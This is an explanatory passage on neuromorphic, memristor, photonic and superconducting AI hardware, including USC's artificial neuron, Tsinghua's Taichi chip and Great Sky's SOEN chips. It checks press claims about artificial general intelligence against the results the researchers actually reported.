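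A memristor's resistance can take many values between its extremes, so one memristor can store more than one bit. An 8-bit weight takes 48 transistors in Loihi 2's SRAM, but two memristors with 16 reliable levels each could hold it. A grid of memristors can also multiply inputs by the weights it stores, which is the most common form of in-memory computing with these devices.

### Multiplying with a grid

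Engineers lay one set of parallel wires across another and put a memristor at every crossing. By Ohm's law, the current through a memristor equals the voltage across it times its conductance, G, which is the inverse of its resistance. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same wire add up. If the rows carry voltages V₁ to Vₙ, the current out of column j is therefore:

Iⱼ = V₁G₁ⱼ + V₂G₂ⱼ + … + VₙGₙⱼ

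This is the basic weighted sum in a neural network, with voltages as the inputs and conductances as the weights. Here is a grid with two rows and two columns. The conductances are in microsiemens, and one microsiemens lets through one microamp per volt.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 50 | 20 |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 10 | 40 |

- Current from column 1: 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 11 microamps
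- Current from column 2: 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 8 microamps

The grid does all four multiplications and both additions at once, without moving any weights to a processor. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 would do about two million operations in one step. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent each weight as the difference between two memristors' conductances.

### Why real grids give inexact answers

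Zixuan Zhao, who helped develop a skin-like computing patch, describes a weight in hardware as "a material—with variability, history and physical limits" in the University of Chicago's *Stretchable AI patch computes on your body, no server required*. Memristors vary too, and two from the same production line respond differently to the same pulse. If the first memristor in the example ends up at 55 microsiemens instead of 50, column 1 gives 12 microamps instead of 11. Equal pulses also change a memristor's conductance by unequal amounts, which *Variability-aware Memristive Crossbars* (2022) lists as a separate source of error. Engineers can measure each memristor and correct it, but random noise still makes the current vary from one reading to the next.

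The stored value also changes with time. *Examining the Role and Limits of Batchnorm Optimization* (2023) describes how conductance falls after programming, which engineers usually model as:

G(T) = G₀ × (T/T₀)^−ν

G₀ is the conductance at time T₀, one second after programming, and ν is the drift coefficient. If ν is 0.05, a memristor loses about 43% of its conductance in a day. The two currents in the example would fall to 6.2 and 4.5 microamps. Scaling both up by the same factor would easily fix this, because their ratio hasn't changed. But if one memristor has a coefficient of 0.04 and its neighbour 0.06, the first will conduct about 25% more than the second after a day, even if they started out equal, and no single scaling factor can correct both.

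The rest of the computer is digital, so converters have to turn numbers into voltages on the way in and currents into numbers on the way out. The converters take up space, use energy and round off the result. *MemIntelli* (2025), a simulator for such hardware, accounts for this rounding. Larger grids need fewer conversions per multiplication. The two-by-two grid needs four conversions for four multiplications, while the 1,000-by-1,000 grid needs 2,000 for a million. But a larger grid also has longer wires, and their resistance lowers the voltage that reaches the far memristors.

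Memristors also wear out as they are rewritten. This is a minor problem for inference, where the weights stay fixed, but a serious one for training, which changes them hundreds of thousands of times. Inference in a standard language model doesn't use only fixed weights, though, because attention multiplies by numbers that the model computes anew for each text. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, still list variation, drift, limited endurance and noise as obstacles to practical use, and see the main application as edge AI, which runs on small devices instead of in data centres. For now, researchers often test bigger networks on simulated memristors, as *Running Conventional Automatic Speech Recognition on Memristor Hardware* (2025) does with a speech recogniser.

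### The University of Southern California's neuron

Joshua Yang's group at the University of Southern California (USC) works with diffusive memristors, which have an insulating layer containing silver. A voltage makes silver ions gather into a thin metal filament. When the filament bridges the layer, the resistance drops sharply, and when the voltage stops, the filament dissolves and the resistance rises again. This reset would be a flaw in a memristor that stores a weight, but the cycle resembles the way a spiking neuron charges, leaks and fires.

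In October 2025 the group published a spiking neuron in *Nature Electronics* that consists of one diffusive memristor, one transistor and one resistor. Conventional designs need tens to hundreds of transistors. In *Ion-Based Memristive Devices Unlock Compact and Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, the researchers list six functions and the part that produces each:

| Function | What the neuron does | Part responsible |
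|---|---|---|
| Leaky integration | Adds up inputs and gradually loses the total | Growing and dissolving filament |
| Threshold firing | Sends a pulse when the total is high enough | Sudden switch in the memristor |
| Intrinsic plasticity | Responds differently after recent activity | Silver left over from earlier filaments |
| Stochasticity | Varies in its response to the same input | Random movement of the ions |
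| Cascaded connection | Drives the next neuron | Transistor |
| Refractory period | Pauses after firing | Transistor's stray capacitance, adjusted by the resistor |

The group made a chip with an array of these neurons in the university's cleanroom. Each has an active area of about 4 square micrometres, according to the lab's photo caption in SciTechDaily's *New Artificial Neurons Physically Replicate the Brain* (2025). The researchers describe this as the footprint of a single transistor, because they stack the neuron's other two parts on top of the transistor. But that transistor is large by industry standards. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, so about 400 of them would fit in the area of one USC neuron. USC's neuron would have to shrink a lot to be smaller than a conventional one from a leading factory, so its size advantage is still a projection.

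*A Compact and All-Round Spiking Artificial Neuron with Diffusive Memristor* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2024), an earlier conference abstract on this design, reports a measured energy use of one picojoule per spike. At that rate, 86 billion neurons each firing once a second would use 0.086 watts, far below the brain's 20 watts. But the device's figure leaves out the energy needed to carry each spike to thousands of synapses, as a brain must, and to apply the synaptic weights, so it is a poor guide to the power a complete artificial brain would need.

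The group modeled one of the neurons mathematically and simulated a network of them on a computer. The simulated network identified spoken digits with 91.35% accuracy. Changing the neurons' settings altered its performance by more than 10%, which supports the group's view that the extra biological functions are useful. But an ordinary computer provided those functions in the simulation, so the hardware's contribution would be to provide them in a smaller, cheaper form.

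### How the announcement arrived at AGI

USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* (2025) says in its subheading that the work could "advance artificial general intelligence (AGI)". The announcement mentions AGI twice more, but never in a quotation from Yang. Yang talks mainly about energy and size, and hopes for sustainable AI with a "similar level of intelligence". That would mean running today's kind of AI with less energy, which is valuable but a different goal from AGI.

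The announcement links the neuron to AGI by analogy with the brain. Brains compute by moving ions, use little power and learn from few examples, so chips that also move ions might share these strengths. Yang points out that a child can learn to recognise handwritten digits from a few examples of each, while a computer typically needs thousands. The published experiments did not reproduce that ability. The simulated network was trained on about 8,000 training recordings from a standard collection, using a version of the usual method adapted to the neuron's behaviour. Building a neuron that fires like a biological one does not reproduce the brain's way of learning, which nobody yet fully understands.

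The researchers claim less in their own writing. Their summary of *A spiking artificial neuron based on one diffusive memristor, one transistor and one resistor* emphasises compactness, efficiency and closeness to biology, and doesn't mention AGI. They are a little more ambitious in the 2024 abstract, where they note that the most advanced AI doesn't match the brain's intelligence and present neuromorphic computing as a route to more powerful AI hardware. The group therefore hopes for more than energy savings, but it has measured only single neurons and one small speech task.

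Five days after the announcement, with no new experiment in between, SciTechDaily published a reworded version and wrote that the breakthrough could "accelerate progress toward" AGI.

Yang says the next step is to integrate large numbers of the artificial neurons and synapses and test how closely they match the brain's efficiency and capabilities. Silver is poorly suited to ordinary chip factories, so the group will have to look for other ions that behave similarly. A large network that learned new digits from a few examples would be much better evidence for the announcement's claim, especially if a simulation of conventional neurons could not do the same.

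### Peking University's brain-mapping chip

In July 2026, a team led by Yang Yuchao of Peking University reported in *Science* a chip that uses memristors to reconstruct the folded surface of a person's brain up to 478 times as fast as an Nvidia A100. The chip runs a neural dynamical system, in which a trained neural network specifies how each point of a surface should move. The chip deforms the surface in many small steps until it has the shape of the brain, without tearing it or making holes.

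Long steps cause errors, and short ones waste time. Conventional programs search for a suitable step size by repeated calculation. The Peking team's memristors store values in a material that switches between crystalline and disordered states. Their conductance falls predictably for a while after programming, and the chip reads the step size from this defect, known as drift. In a commentary in *Science*, Zheng and Valov (2026) put the time for one step at 2.12 milliseconds, with an error of at most one part in ten million.

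The headline *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (Peking University, 2026) is easy to misread. Signals in the cortex take tens of milliseconds, and the chip finishes a step in less time than that. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) reports that a whole reconstruction takes up to half a second. Because the chip has only one calculation to perform, neither figure measures speed of thought.

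The 478-fold figure is the top of a range that starts at about 50, and Zheng and Valov note that the comparison holds at the paper's own error tolerance and level of surface detail. The A100 is a general-purpose GPU from 2020, built for parallel work, while the steps in this task have to run one after another. The Peking chip was only 4 to 36 times as fast as chips designed for neural dynamics, and used between a twelfth and a twenty-fifth of the power. Those tests covered the basic calculation instead of the full reconstruction, but the smaller gap suggests that much of the advantage over the A100 comes from specialisation.

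Storing weights in memristors can explain only a little of the speed-up. According to Zheng and Valov, moving weights takes about a quarter of the time on conventional hardware. Removing that quarter would make the task 1.33 times as fast. Most of the remaining gain must come from other parts of the design, such as using drift to set step sizes. A language model has no step sizes to set, so drift would again be an error in the weights.

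The chip is also tiny, with memristor arrays that cover 0.28 square millimetres and are made with a 40-nanometre process. A flat grid with 40-nanometre wires and gaps would fit at most about 44 million cells in that area, fewer than AlexNet had parameters in 2012. A larger version would need reliable control of many more devices. Zheng and Valov ask whether each cell can hold more levels, whether the controlled drift stays stable over a wider range of temperatures, and how much error builds up over long use.

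Yang Yuchao told Guangming Daily (2026) that the chip could help with navigation during brain surgery and early screening for Alzheimer's disease. Those are good reasons to build it even if it isn't a step towards general intelligence.

### Northwestern's heartbeat detector

A week after the *Science* paper, engineers at Northwestern University reported a device that responds mainly to unexpected signals. They modelled it on the cerebellum, where excitatory and inhibitory signals normally balance until something unexpected happens. Northwestern's *AI gets a cerebellum* (2026) reports that the device identified abnormal heartbeats with over 98% accuracy, within a fifth of a heartbeat, using about 10,000 times fewer operations than conventional AI.

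The device is a memtransistor, which combines a memristor's memory with a transistor's control. Its channel is a layer of molybdenum disulfide a few atoms thick, and one of its two electrodes partly overlaps the channel, with a thin insulator in between. Because of this asymmetry, the device's response to a series of pulses gradually grows when the voltage is applied in one direction, but starts strong and quickly fades when the voltage is reversed. A network can compare the two responses to tell a familiar rhythm from a new one.

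The university's announcement describes giving heart recordings to the device, but Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* reports that the team measured how individual memtransistors responded to pulses, then used the results to simulate a network of them. The 98% accuracy therefore comes from a simulation based on measurements of real components. It may also be too low for a wearable monitor. A heart beats about 100,000 times a day, so misjudging 2% of normal beats would cause about 2,000 false alarms daily.

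The 10,000-fold saving is relative to a standard transformer running on the same heart recordings. A small conventional program written to detect irregular heartbeats would have been a harder test, because a transformer uses much more computation than the task needs. The saving is also in operations, not energy. Mark Hersam, one of the study's leaders, expects it to carry over to real hardware, but told Live Science that speed and energy use will depend on the finished devices. The team has not yet scaled these to the level of commercial silicon chips.

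Most of the saving comes from ignoring input that follows a familiar pattern. A heart monitor can do this nearly all day, but a language model can't skip most of a contract just because it looks like other contracts, since the meaning may depend on any clause. Dravid, Sangwan and colleagues (2026) don't suggest otherwise. In the abstract of *Cerebellum-Inspired Memtransistors Enable Emergent Differentiation for Hardware-Efficient Novelty Detection*, they present the work as a route to fast detection of unusual events on small devices.

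Hersam says the team has reproduced only one part of the cerebellum's circuit so far. The team next wants to imitate how the brain learns from repetition and stops treating an event as a surprise once it has happened often enough.

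## Taichi, a light-based chip presented as hardware for general intelligence

Taichi is a chip that computes with light. Lu Fang, Qionghai Dai and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing presented it in *Science* in April 2024, in a paper titled *Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence*. A chiplet is a small chip designed to work alongside others, and TOPS/W means trillions of operations per second per watt. The university's 2024 announcement has the same title. USC's researchers, by contrast, did not mention artificial general intelligence in their own summary of their artificial neuron.

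### How light multiplies and adds

Photonic computing uses light waves to do arithmetic. Its usual building block is the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, in which two beams mix, a heater slightly delays one of them, and they mix again. The beams reinforce each other where their crests coincide and cancel where a crest meets a trough, which is called interference. If the beams have strengths x₁ and x₂ and the heater's setting corresponds to an angle θ, the two outputs are:

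y₁ = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ

y₂ = −x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ

With θ at 30°, x₁ at 1 and x₂ at 0.5, the outputs are about 1.12 and −0.07. The minus sign means the wave is upside down. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and a mesh of interferometers can apply a much larger table of weights. According to *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, such a mesh uses energy mainly to generate the light, set the delays and detect the outputs.

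The mesh grows quickly, though, as the table of weights gets larger. According to *Space-efficient optical computing with an integrated chip diffractive neural network*, a 10-by-10 table takes 100 interferometers and about 5 square millimetres. At that density, a 1,000-by-1,000 table would cover about 60 times the area of an Nvidia H100. The mesh also loses light at each stage. If each stage let through 99% of the light, 53% would remain after 64 stages and 0.004% after 1,000.

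Diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through tiny structures, takes less space. Light from each structure reaches many points in the next layer and overlaps with light from the others. *A guidance to intelligent metamaterials and metamaterials intelligence* describes how designers treat each structure as a neuron and adjust how it changes the passing light until the layers together perform the desired multiplication. The structures need no power of their own, but on a chip their effect is usually fixed when the chip is made.

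Taichi combines the two methods. One diffractive stage compresses the input, a small array of interferometers applies adjustable weights, and another diffractive stage produces the output. Chen and Shen (2024), in *Large-scale distributed diffractive-interference hybrid photonic chiplets*, report that only about 160 of the design's 4,256 neurons (3.8%) are adjustable. Hang Chen is a Tsinghua researcher, and Yichen Shen runs Lightelligence, a company that makes photonic chips.

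Errors in analogue optics build up from layer to layer, so Taichi's designers made it broad and shallow. They use a binary code to divide a large task into smaller ones for separate optical units. For example, each unit could answer one yes-or-no question about a handwritten character. Eleven answers can distinguish 2,048 characters, and extra questions can help correct a wrong answer.

The team reported a network of 13.96 million neurons, equivalent to about 3,280 copies of the 4,256-neuron design. The researchers tested only several chiplets, according to Live Science's *China develops new light-based chiplet that could power artificial general intelligence*, so the total probably counts the same hardware many times with different settings. A diffractive neuron has roughly one value to learn, whereas a unit in an ordinary network has a weight for every input, so Taichi's network is closer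 in size to an ordinary network with 14 million parameters. That is under a quarter of the 60 million in AlexNet, a network from 2012.

### What Taichi could do

Taichi's main test used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Taichi identified 91.89% of them correctly, while random guessing would get about 0.06%. The test was far harder than those used for earlier photonic chips, which typically had to tell apart four vowels or ten digits. But conventional programs had handled Omniglot well for years. Omniglot's creators introduced it to study learning from a single example, and in 2015 their program slightly outperformed people at picking out a new character from 20 after seeing it once.

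On mini-ImageNet, which has 100 categories of photographs, Taichi was 87.74% accurate. By 2022 the best conventional networks were about 91% accurate on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Chen and Shen also report that Taichi was about as accurate as VGG-16, a conventional network from 2014, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories.

Taichi composed music by starting from random noise and repeatedly choosing notes, treating each choice as a classification. Over 500 rounds, the music's "Bach-index", a measure of its resemblance to Bach's style, rose from 6.61% to 95.17%. Another network produced pictures in the style of a particular artist. Conventional networks had been imitating painters since 2015, and in 2016 a Sony program called DeepBach wrote harmonies that about half of its listeners took for Bach's. GPT-4, which could answer questions on most subjects, had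 been available for a year when Taichi appeared.

These results were an advance for optical chips because they showed that many small, imprecise units could share a task too large for one of them. The results are weak evidence about general capability, since each network did one job and none of the jobs required reasoning or language.

### What 160 trillion operations per watt leaves out

*Optical neural networks*, a 2024 review, lists theoretical efficiencies of 160.82 trillion operations per second per watt for Taichi, 4.65 for a Google TPU and 1.65 for a Huawei AI chip. Tsinghua University calls Taichi's figure an "on-chip" efficiency. On-chip figures leave out equipment off the chip, which usually includes the lasers, the memory and many of the converters between electrical signals and light.

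The converters are hard to avoid. A neural network needs a nonlinear function between its layers, because two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to a single one. Most photonic systems compute this function electronically, so the signal has to be converted between layers. Scheffler (2025) reports in *World First* that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania have built a chip that computes the function with a second beam of light.

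An optical chip's reported efficiency can depend heavily on which components are counted. The efficiency of Lightelligence's PACE processor falls by over 40% when its lasers are included. *High-clockrate free-space optical in-memory computing* gives a fuller estimate for another optical system, counting its lasers, converters and readout circuits.

| System | Trillion operations per second per watt | What the figure covers |
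|---|---|---|
| Taichi | 160 | Optical chip |
| PACE | 4.21 | Packaged accelerator without lasers |
| PACE | 2.38 | Packaged accelerator with lasers |
| Free-space optical system | about 3 | Lasers, converters and readout (estimate) |
| Nvidia H100 | about 5 | Electronic chip |

At 160 trillion operations per second per watt, one operation takes about 6 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule). The free-space system needs about 370 femtojoules per operation in total. If the optical arithmetic used 6 of those, reducing its energy use to zero would cut the total by less than 2%.

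As with memristor grids, larger optical systems need fewer conversions per multiplication, so they could be much more efficient. The free-space system's designers estimate that a version with 1,024 lasers, each feeding 1,024 channels, might reach 500 trillion operations per second per watt. *What is next for LLMs?*, a review of photonic chips for language models, finds that the most advanced ones already beat electronics by orders of magnitude, but its comparison uses a figure of 0.63 for an Nvidia GPU, about an eighth of the H100's figure in the table. A fair test would measure the electricity each complete machine uses while running the same model at the same accuracy.

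### How Taichi became hardware for AGI

Tsinghua's announcement describes sorting images into a thousand categories and generating content as "complex on-chip AGI tasks". AlexNet could sort images into a thousand categories in 2012, and it was not considered a general intelligence. The announcement also refers to "modern AGIs", as though they already existed. AGI here seems to mean today's large AI models, so the paper's title refers to efficient hardware for those models. Readers who take AGI to mean human-level AI will think the title claims much more.

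Live Science's headline used AGI in the bigger sense, as AI "smarter than humans". According to the article, the scientists argued that a sufficiently scaled-up system could train and run a future AGI. In a more cautious passage that the article quotes from the paper, the researchers expect Taichi to speed up the development of optical hardware as "critical support for the foundation model and a new era of AGI". A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-4, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Live Science also explained that the tests were a proof of concept and that no blueprint for AGI exists.

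Without a design for general intelligence, nobody can calculate how many chiplets it would need, but today's models give some idea of the scale. *Scalable photonic reservoir computing for parallel machine learning tasks* reports that one Taichi chiplet performs 6.63 trillion operations a second. Even if it could do all the arithmetic of training, a chiplet would need about 2.4 million years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4, and a million chiplets would need over two years. They would also need enough memory and converters to keep up with that speed.

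Attention would also be an obstacle, as it is for memristors, because its numbers change with each text, while about 96% of Taichi's neurons are fixed. The experiments therefore don't support the claim that adding more chiplets would be enough.

### Training with light

In August 2024 the same Tsinghua laboratory published a way to train optical networks on the device itself. Engineers usually train such a network in a computer simulation and copy the settings to the device, but small flaws make the real device behave differently. Backpropagation on the device would require sending the errors backwards through it, which takes very precise alignment. In *Fully forward mode training for optical neural networks*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a symmetrical system, in which light travelling forwards changes in the same way as light travelling backwards would. They could therefore send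 both the data and the errors forwards, measure the light that came out, and calculate how to correct each setting.

An eight-layer network that sorted pictures of clothing into ten categories scored 96.0% in simulation but only 58.8% when the team copied its settings to the equipment. Training on the equipment raised this to 92.5%. A four-layer network scored about 60% on harder photographs from CIFAR and ImageNet, with four categories each, where guessing would give 25%.

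This work bears more directly on forecasts than Taichi does, because it concerns training. But the light modulators in the main experiments could change their patterns at most 60 times a second, and electronics still loaded the data and handled the steps between layers. Xue and colleagues report an efficiency of 5.4 million trillion operations per second per watt for one recognition test. They based this figure on the energy of the light reaching the camera, about one photon per pixel, but the laser and camera use far more energy. In a later statement, Tsinghua University (2024) presented Taichi and the training method together as support for "a new era of AGI".

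Training on photonic chips is still at a very small scale. *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the first fully integrated silicon photonic network that can do all of its backpropagation on the chip. The network has two inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output, with 24 connections in total.

### Photonic processors since Taichi

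The American company Lightmatter has come closest to a general-purpose photonic processor. In *A New Kind of Computer*, published alongside a *Nature* paper in April 2025, chief executive Nick Harris reports that the processor ran standard AI models without modification and almost as accurately as a 32-bit digital computer. The models included ResNet for images, BERT for language and a program that plays Atari games. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* adds a small text generator that used a collection of Shakespeare's writing.

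These models date from the 2010s or are very small, but running them unchanged is better evidence of versatility than any of Taichi's tests. Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 trillion per watt. An H100 performs about 1.4 trillion per watt with 16-bit numbers and is about 15 times as fast. Lightmatter's package also contains 50 billion transistors, because electronics still have to store the data and control about a million photonic components.

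LightGen is a chip that generates images, 3D scenes and video. Chen, Sun and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua described it in *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (*Science*, December 2025). They designed it to change the size of its internal representation optically, which avoids some slow conversions. Zhang, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, wrote that it has over two million photonic neurons and was more than 100 times as fast and as energy-efficient as Nvidia's leading hardware. If this advantage carries over to commercial image generators, LightGen could make them much cheaper to run, but it is specialised for generating visual content.

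More general photonic hardware remains small. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor that fits in a standard server rack and works with PyTorch, a common AI programming tool, but its optical grid has nine inputs and three outputs. Han and colleagues find that experimental photonic chips typically handle tables of weights with tens to hundreds of rows, while competitive AI accelerators handle thousands. A small chip can process a large table piece by piece, but each piece needs its own conversions. Heat is also a problem because it spreads from one component to its neighbours and changes their delay.

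News outlets still connect such work with AGI. In November 2025, a team led by Yufeng Zhang of Aalto University in Finland showed how to perform several matrix multiplications in a single pass of light. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Made AI at the Speed of Light a Reality* called this a step towards "AGI hardware". Zhang talked about speeding up AI tasks and estimated that companies could add the method to their existing platforms within three to five years.

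### Light that connects conventional chips

Most of the light in today's AI data centres carries data rather than computing. Optical links turn a chip's electrical signals into pulses of light, send them through a fibre and turn them back at the other end, while ordinary electronic chips do the arithmetic. In headlines, this is easy to confuse with computing by light. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026), for example, reports on a Peking University system that uses light to link standard electronic chips.

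These links are already commercial products. Nvidia's Quantum-X switch, released in 2025, places the optical parts beside the electronic ones and moves up to 115.2 trillion bits a second. According to Han and colleagues, it is 3.5 times as energy-efficient as a design with separate plug-in optical modules. Lightmatter now also focuses on links. Harris wrote that even if arithmetic used almost no energy, moving data would still limit efficiency, and that the problem today is connecting millions of chips.

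*Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, August 2026) presents Lightmatter's modelling of how optical links would affect the stage in which a language model processes its prompt. Madhavan, Carson and colleagues estimate that the world's AI models process over 100 trillion tokens a day, while training a model uses about 30 trillion over three months.

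Better links could therefore help AI sooner than photonic arithmetic, because developers can keep their existing chips and software. The gain depends on how much of the time those chips spend waiting for data. If they wait 30% of the time, perfect links would make them about 1.43 times as productive, which is roughly how much performance per dollar ordinarily improves in a year. Light can also connect less conventional hardware, such as the superconducting circuits that the company Great Sky is developing.

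## Great Sky's superconducting chip

Great Sky, a company in Boulder, Colorado, develops chips whose artificial neurons compute with superconducting circuits and signal to one another with light. Its four founders had spent 12 years on the technology at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In March 2026, Great Sky announced that it had raised $14 million. Before the company existed, its chief executive, Jeffrey Shainline, argued in *Optoelectronic Intelligence* (2020) that such hardware has "unique potential to achieve general intelligence". The paper appeared in *Applied Physics Letters* the following year. Unlike Taichi's developers, who mainly reported efficiency and test scores, Shainline gave reasons that can be checked one at a time.

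### Superconducting neurons

A superconductor carries current without resistance when it is cold enough. Great Sky's chips run at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero. Shainline calls the design a superconducting optoelectronic network, or SOEN.

When a neuron in a SOEN fires, its light source sends a faint pulse into waveguides, narrow channels that branch to other neurons. Each receiving synapse has a single-photon detector, a thin superconducting wire that carries a steady current. One photon, the smallest possible amount of light, briefly destroys the superconductivity in part of the wire, which diverts the current into the synapse's circuit.

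That circuit contains Josephson junctions, each made of two superconductors with a thin barrier between them. Current crosses the barrier without resistance up to a critical value. Above that value, the junction produces very short voltage pulses. Each pulse adds a fixed amount of current to a superconducting loop, so the loop adds up its inputs as a spiking neuron does. If the designer includes a small resistor, the total leaks away over time.

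A loop without a resistor keeps its current indefinitely, so it can store a connection's strength, or weight. In a related design that NIST described in 2025, a positive current makes the connection strengthen the receiving neuron's signal, a negative current makes it weaken the signal, and zero current blocks it. *Superconductors and Light Will Transform AI* (Shainline, 2026) reports that a memory circuit with four junctions can store about 12 bits, or 4,096 levels, and takes a nanosecond to reprogram. The stored current needs no power supply, but it disappears if the loop warms up. A computer can read out the weights and copy them to another chip, although the copy may be inexact, as with other analogue hardware.

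Cooling uses far more energy than the circuits do. Even a perfect refrigerator would need (300 − 4) ÷ 4, or 74 joules, to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature. In *SOENs in Space* (2026), Shainline puts the practical figure at about 385 joules. In 2020 he assumed 1,000, and argued that cold detectors would make up for the energy spent on cooling because they respond to one photon, while detectors at room temperature need several thousand.

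### From communication to general intelligence

Shainline defines general intelligence as the ability to take in different kinds of knowledge and combine them into a coherent picture of the world. The brain does this with many specialised regions that exchange information, so he infers that generally intelligent hardware needs dense, fast communication between its parts.

He uses a random network to illustrate how dense the connections must be. If each neuron has k connections, a signal can reach about k neurons in one step and k² in two. So for any neuron to reach any other in two steps, k must be about the square root of the number of neurons. In a network of a million neurons, each needs 1,000 connections, and in a network of 100 million, each needs 10,000. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, has roughly 100 million neurons with 10,000 or more connections each.

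Shainline next argues that light carries these signals best. An electrical circuit has to charge every wire it drives, and a superconducting circuit can usually drive only two others directly. Electronic chips therefore send messages through shared switches, where the messages queue. Light can branch into thousands of waveguides without charging any of them.

But waveguides take up a lot of space. Shainline estimates how many neurons fit on a wafer, the disc of silicon on which factories make chips, with this formula:

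N = 2√2 × r² × (p ÷ wk)²

Here r is the wafer's radius, p is the number of stacked layers of waveguides, w is the spacing between waveguides and k is the number of connections per neuron. A 30-centimetre wafer with six layers, a spacing of 1.5 micrometres and 1,000 connections per neuron holds about a million neurons, as many as a bumblebee's brain. He cites an estimate of 250 million electronic neurons per wafer, but with 1,000 connections each they could fire only ten times a second. His optical neurons could fire up to 20 million times a second. At those rates the optical wafer would send about 8,000 times as many signals, so the premise is well supported if the devices perform as planned.

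The last premise is that Josephson junctions offer more speed for their energy than any other known circuit element. Even if that is true, the light sources may matter more for total energy use. The first optical link that Shainline's team built on a chip had an efficiency of 5 × 10⁻⁷, while large systems would need about 10⁻³. Shainline assumed 10⁻⁴ when he calculated that a network with as many neurons as the human cortex, spread over 10,000 wafers, would use 10 megawatts, including cooling. If the light sources use nearly all of that power, the network would use 2 gigawatts at the efficiency his team had measured. His 2026 calculations assume an efficiency of 1%, which is 20,000 times that of the first link.

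### Whether communication is what limits intelligence

If all three premises are true, SOENs would be excellent at communication. But they would have unique potential for general intelligence only if poor communication is what limits other machines.

Communication limits how fast today's AI runs, since GPUs often wait for weights or for data from other chips. But a slower connection only delays a digital computer's answer and doesn't change it. Language models also already have dense communication, because attention lets each token draw directly on every earlier one. Software provides these connections, though computing them takes the hardware extra time and energy.

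Shainline's definition of general intelligence favours his conclusion because it makes combining information the central ability. The broader test by Hendrycks and colleagues points to a different weakness, storing new long-term memories. Great Sky says its chips are well suited to continual learning because each weight is stored in the circuit that uses it. A simulation by Michael Schneider and colleagues at NIST gives this some support. Their simulated superconducting network, which adjusts its own weights, learned new tasks 100 times as fast as earlier networks after its initial training. That result doesn't show how well the network kept what it already knew.

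In *Perspective on DeepSeek from Great Sky*, Shainline (2025) points to recent language models as further evidence. DeepSeek's model contains many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. He compares these experts to columns of neurons in the cortex, and the model's attention to the work of the hippocampus. He concludes that AI developers are adopting the mechanisms he designed SOENs for. But DeepSeek's developers did this on GPUs. Their success may show that a brain-like organisation is useful, but it also shows that AI can have one without brain-like hardware.

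Researchers could test the argument in simulation before anyone builds a large SOEN. *Phenomenological Model of Superconducting Optoelectronic Loop Neurons* (2022) describes a simplified model of the circuits that runs 10,000 times as fast as a detailed simulation and is accurate to one part in 10,000. Researchers could use such a model to train a small, densely connected network and see whether it learned more from the same data than a transformer of the same size.

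Shainline wrote in 2020 that "hardware improvements will not lead to AGI without further theoretical insights," adding that researchers still had to learn how to train such networks and make them intelligent. He expected a cortex-sized SOEN to run 30,000 times as fast as the brain, and Great Sky now talks of a million times. A machine that thought as well as a person at either speed would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's weak sense, but there is no design for a machine that thinks that well.

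### The fusion demonstration

In October 2026 Great Sky and its partners announced that the company's latest chip had analysed data from a fusion experiment. Brookhaven National Laboratory titled its announcement *First-of-a-Kind Super Intelligence Chips Successfully Analyze Fusion Plasmas* (2026), using "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. In its own version, published by Business News This Week, Great Sky calls the device an AI chip.

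The data came from real and simulated tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that use magnetic fields to confine plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas. In two of the three tasks, the chip used recordings from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to classify anomalies and to predict disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly escapes confinement. In the third, the chip used simulated data from Google DeepMind's TORAX program to predict sawtooth instabilities, in which the plasma's core repeatedly heats and then abruptly cools.

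The chip processed the recordings at their full rate of a million samples per second, or one microsecond per sample. Great Sky's first chip was faster, classifying up to 10 million small images a second. Silicon chips can also process a million samples per second. A network with about 1,000 parameters needs about 2,000 operations per sample, or 2 billion a second, and an ordinary laptop can do more than that. Responding to each sample within a microsecond is harder, but physicists at CERN already use small neural networks on reprogrammable silicon chips to screen particle collisions that occur 40 million times a second.

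Brookhaven presents the chip as fast enough for environments where conventional silicon fails. A comparison with a good silicon chip on the same recordings would test this, but Great Sky's announcement doesn't include one. The announcement also leaves out the chip's accuracy on each task and how far ahead it predicted a disruption. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that a paper is in preparation.

Conventional computers have already gone further at DIII-D. SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun* describes PACMAN, a set of AI models that helped control live plasma in five experiments, making each round of decisions in about 20 milliseconds. TecnoAndroid's *PACMAN, l’IA di Princeton che controlla il plasma da fusione* reports that in one experiment PACMAN predicted a dangerous instability about 200 milliseconds ahead and adjusted the plasma to prevent it. Great Sky's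 chip can take in new measurements 20,000 times as often as PACMAN makes decisions. That could help with faster instabilities if the tokamak's magnets and heaters can also react quickly enough. The team plans to install a chip at DIII-D in 2027.

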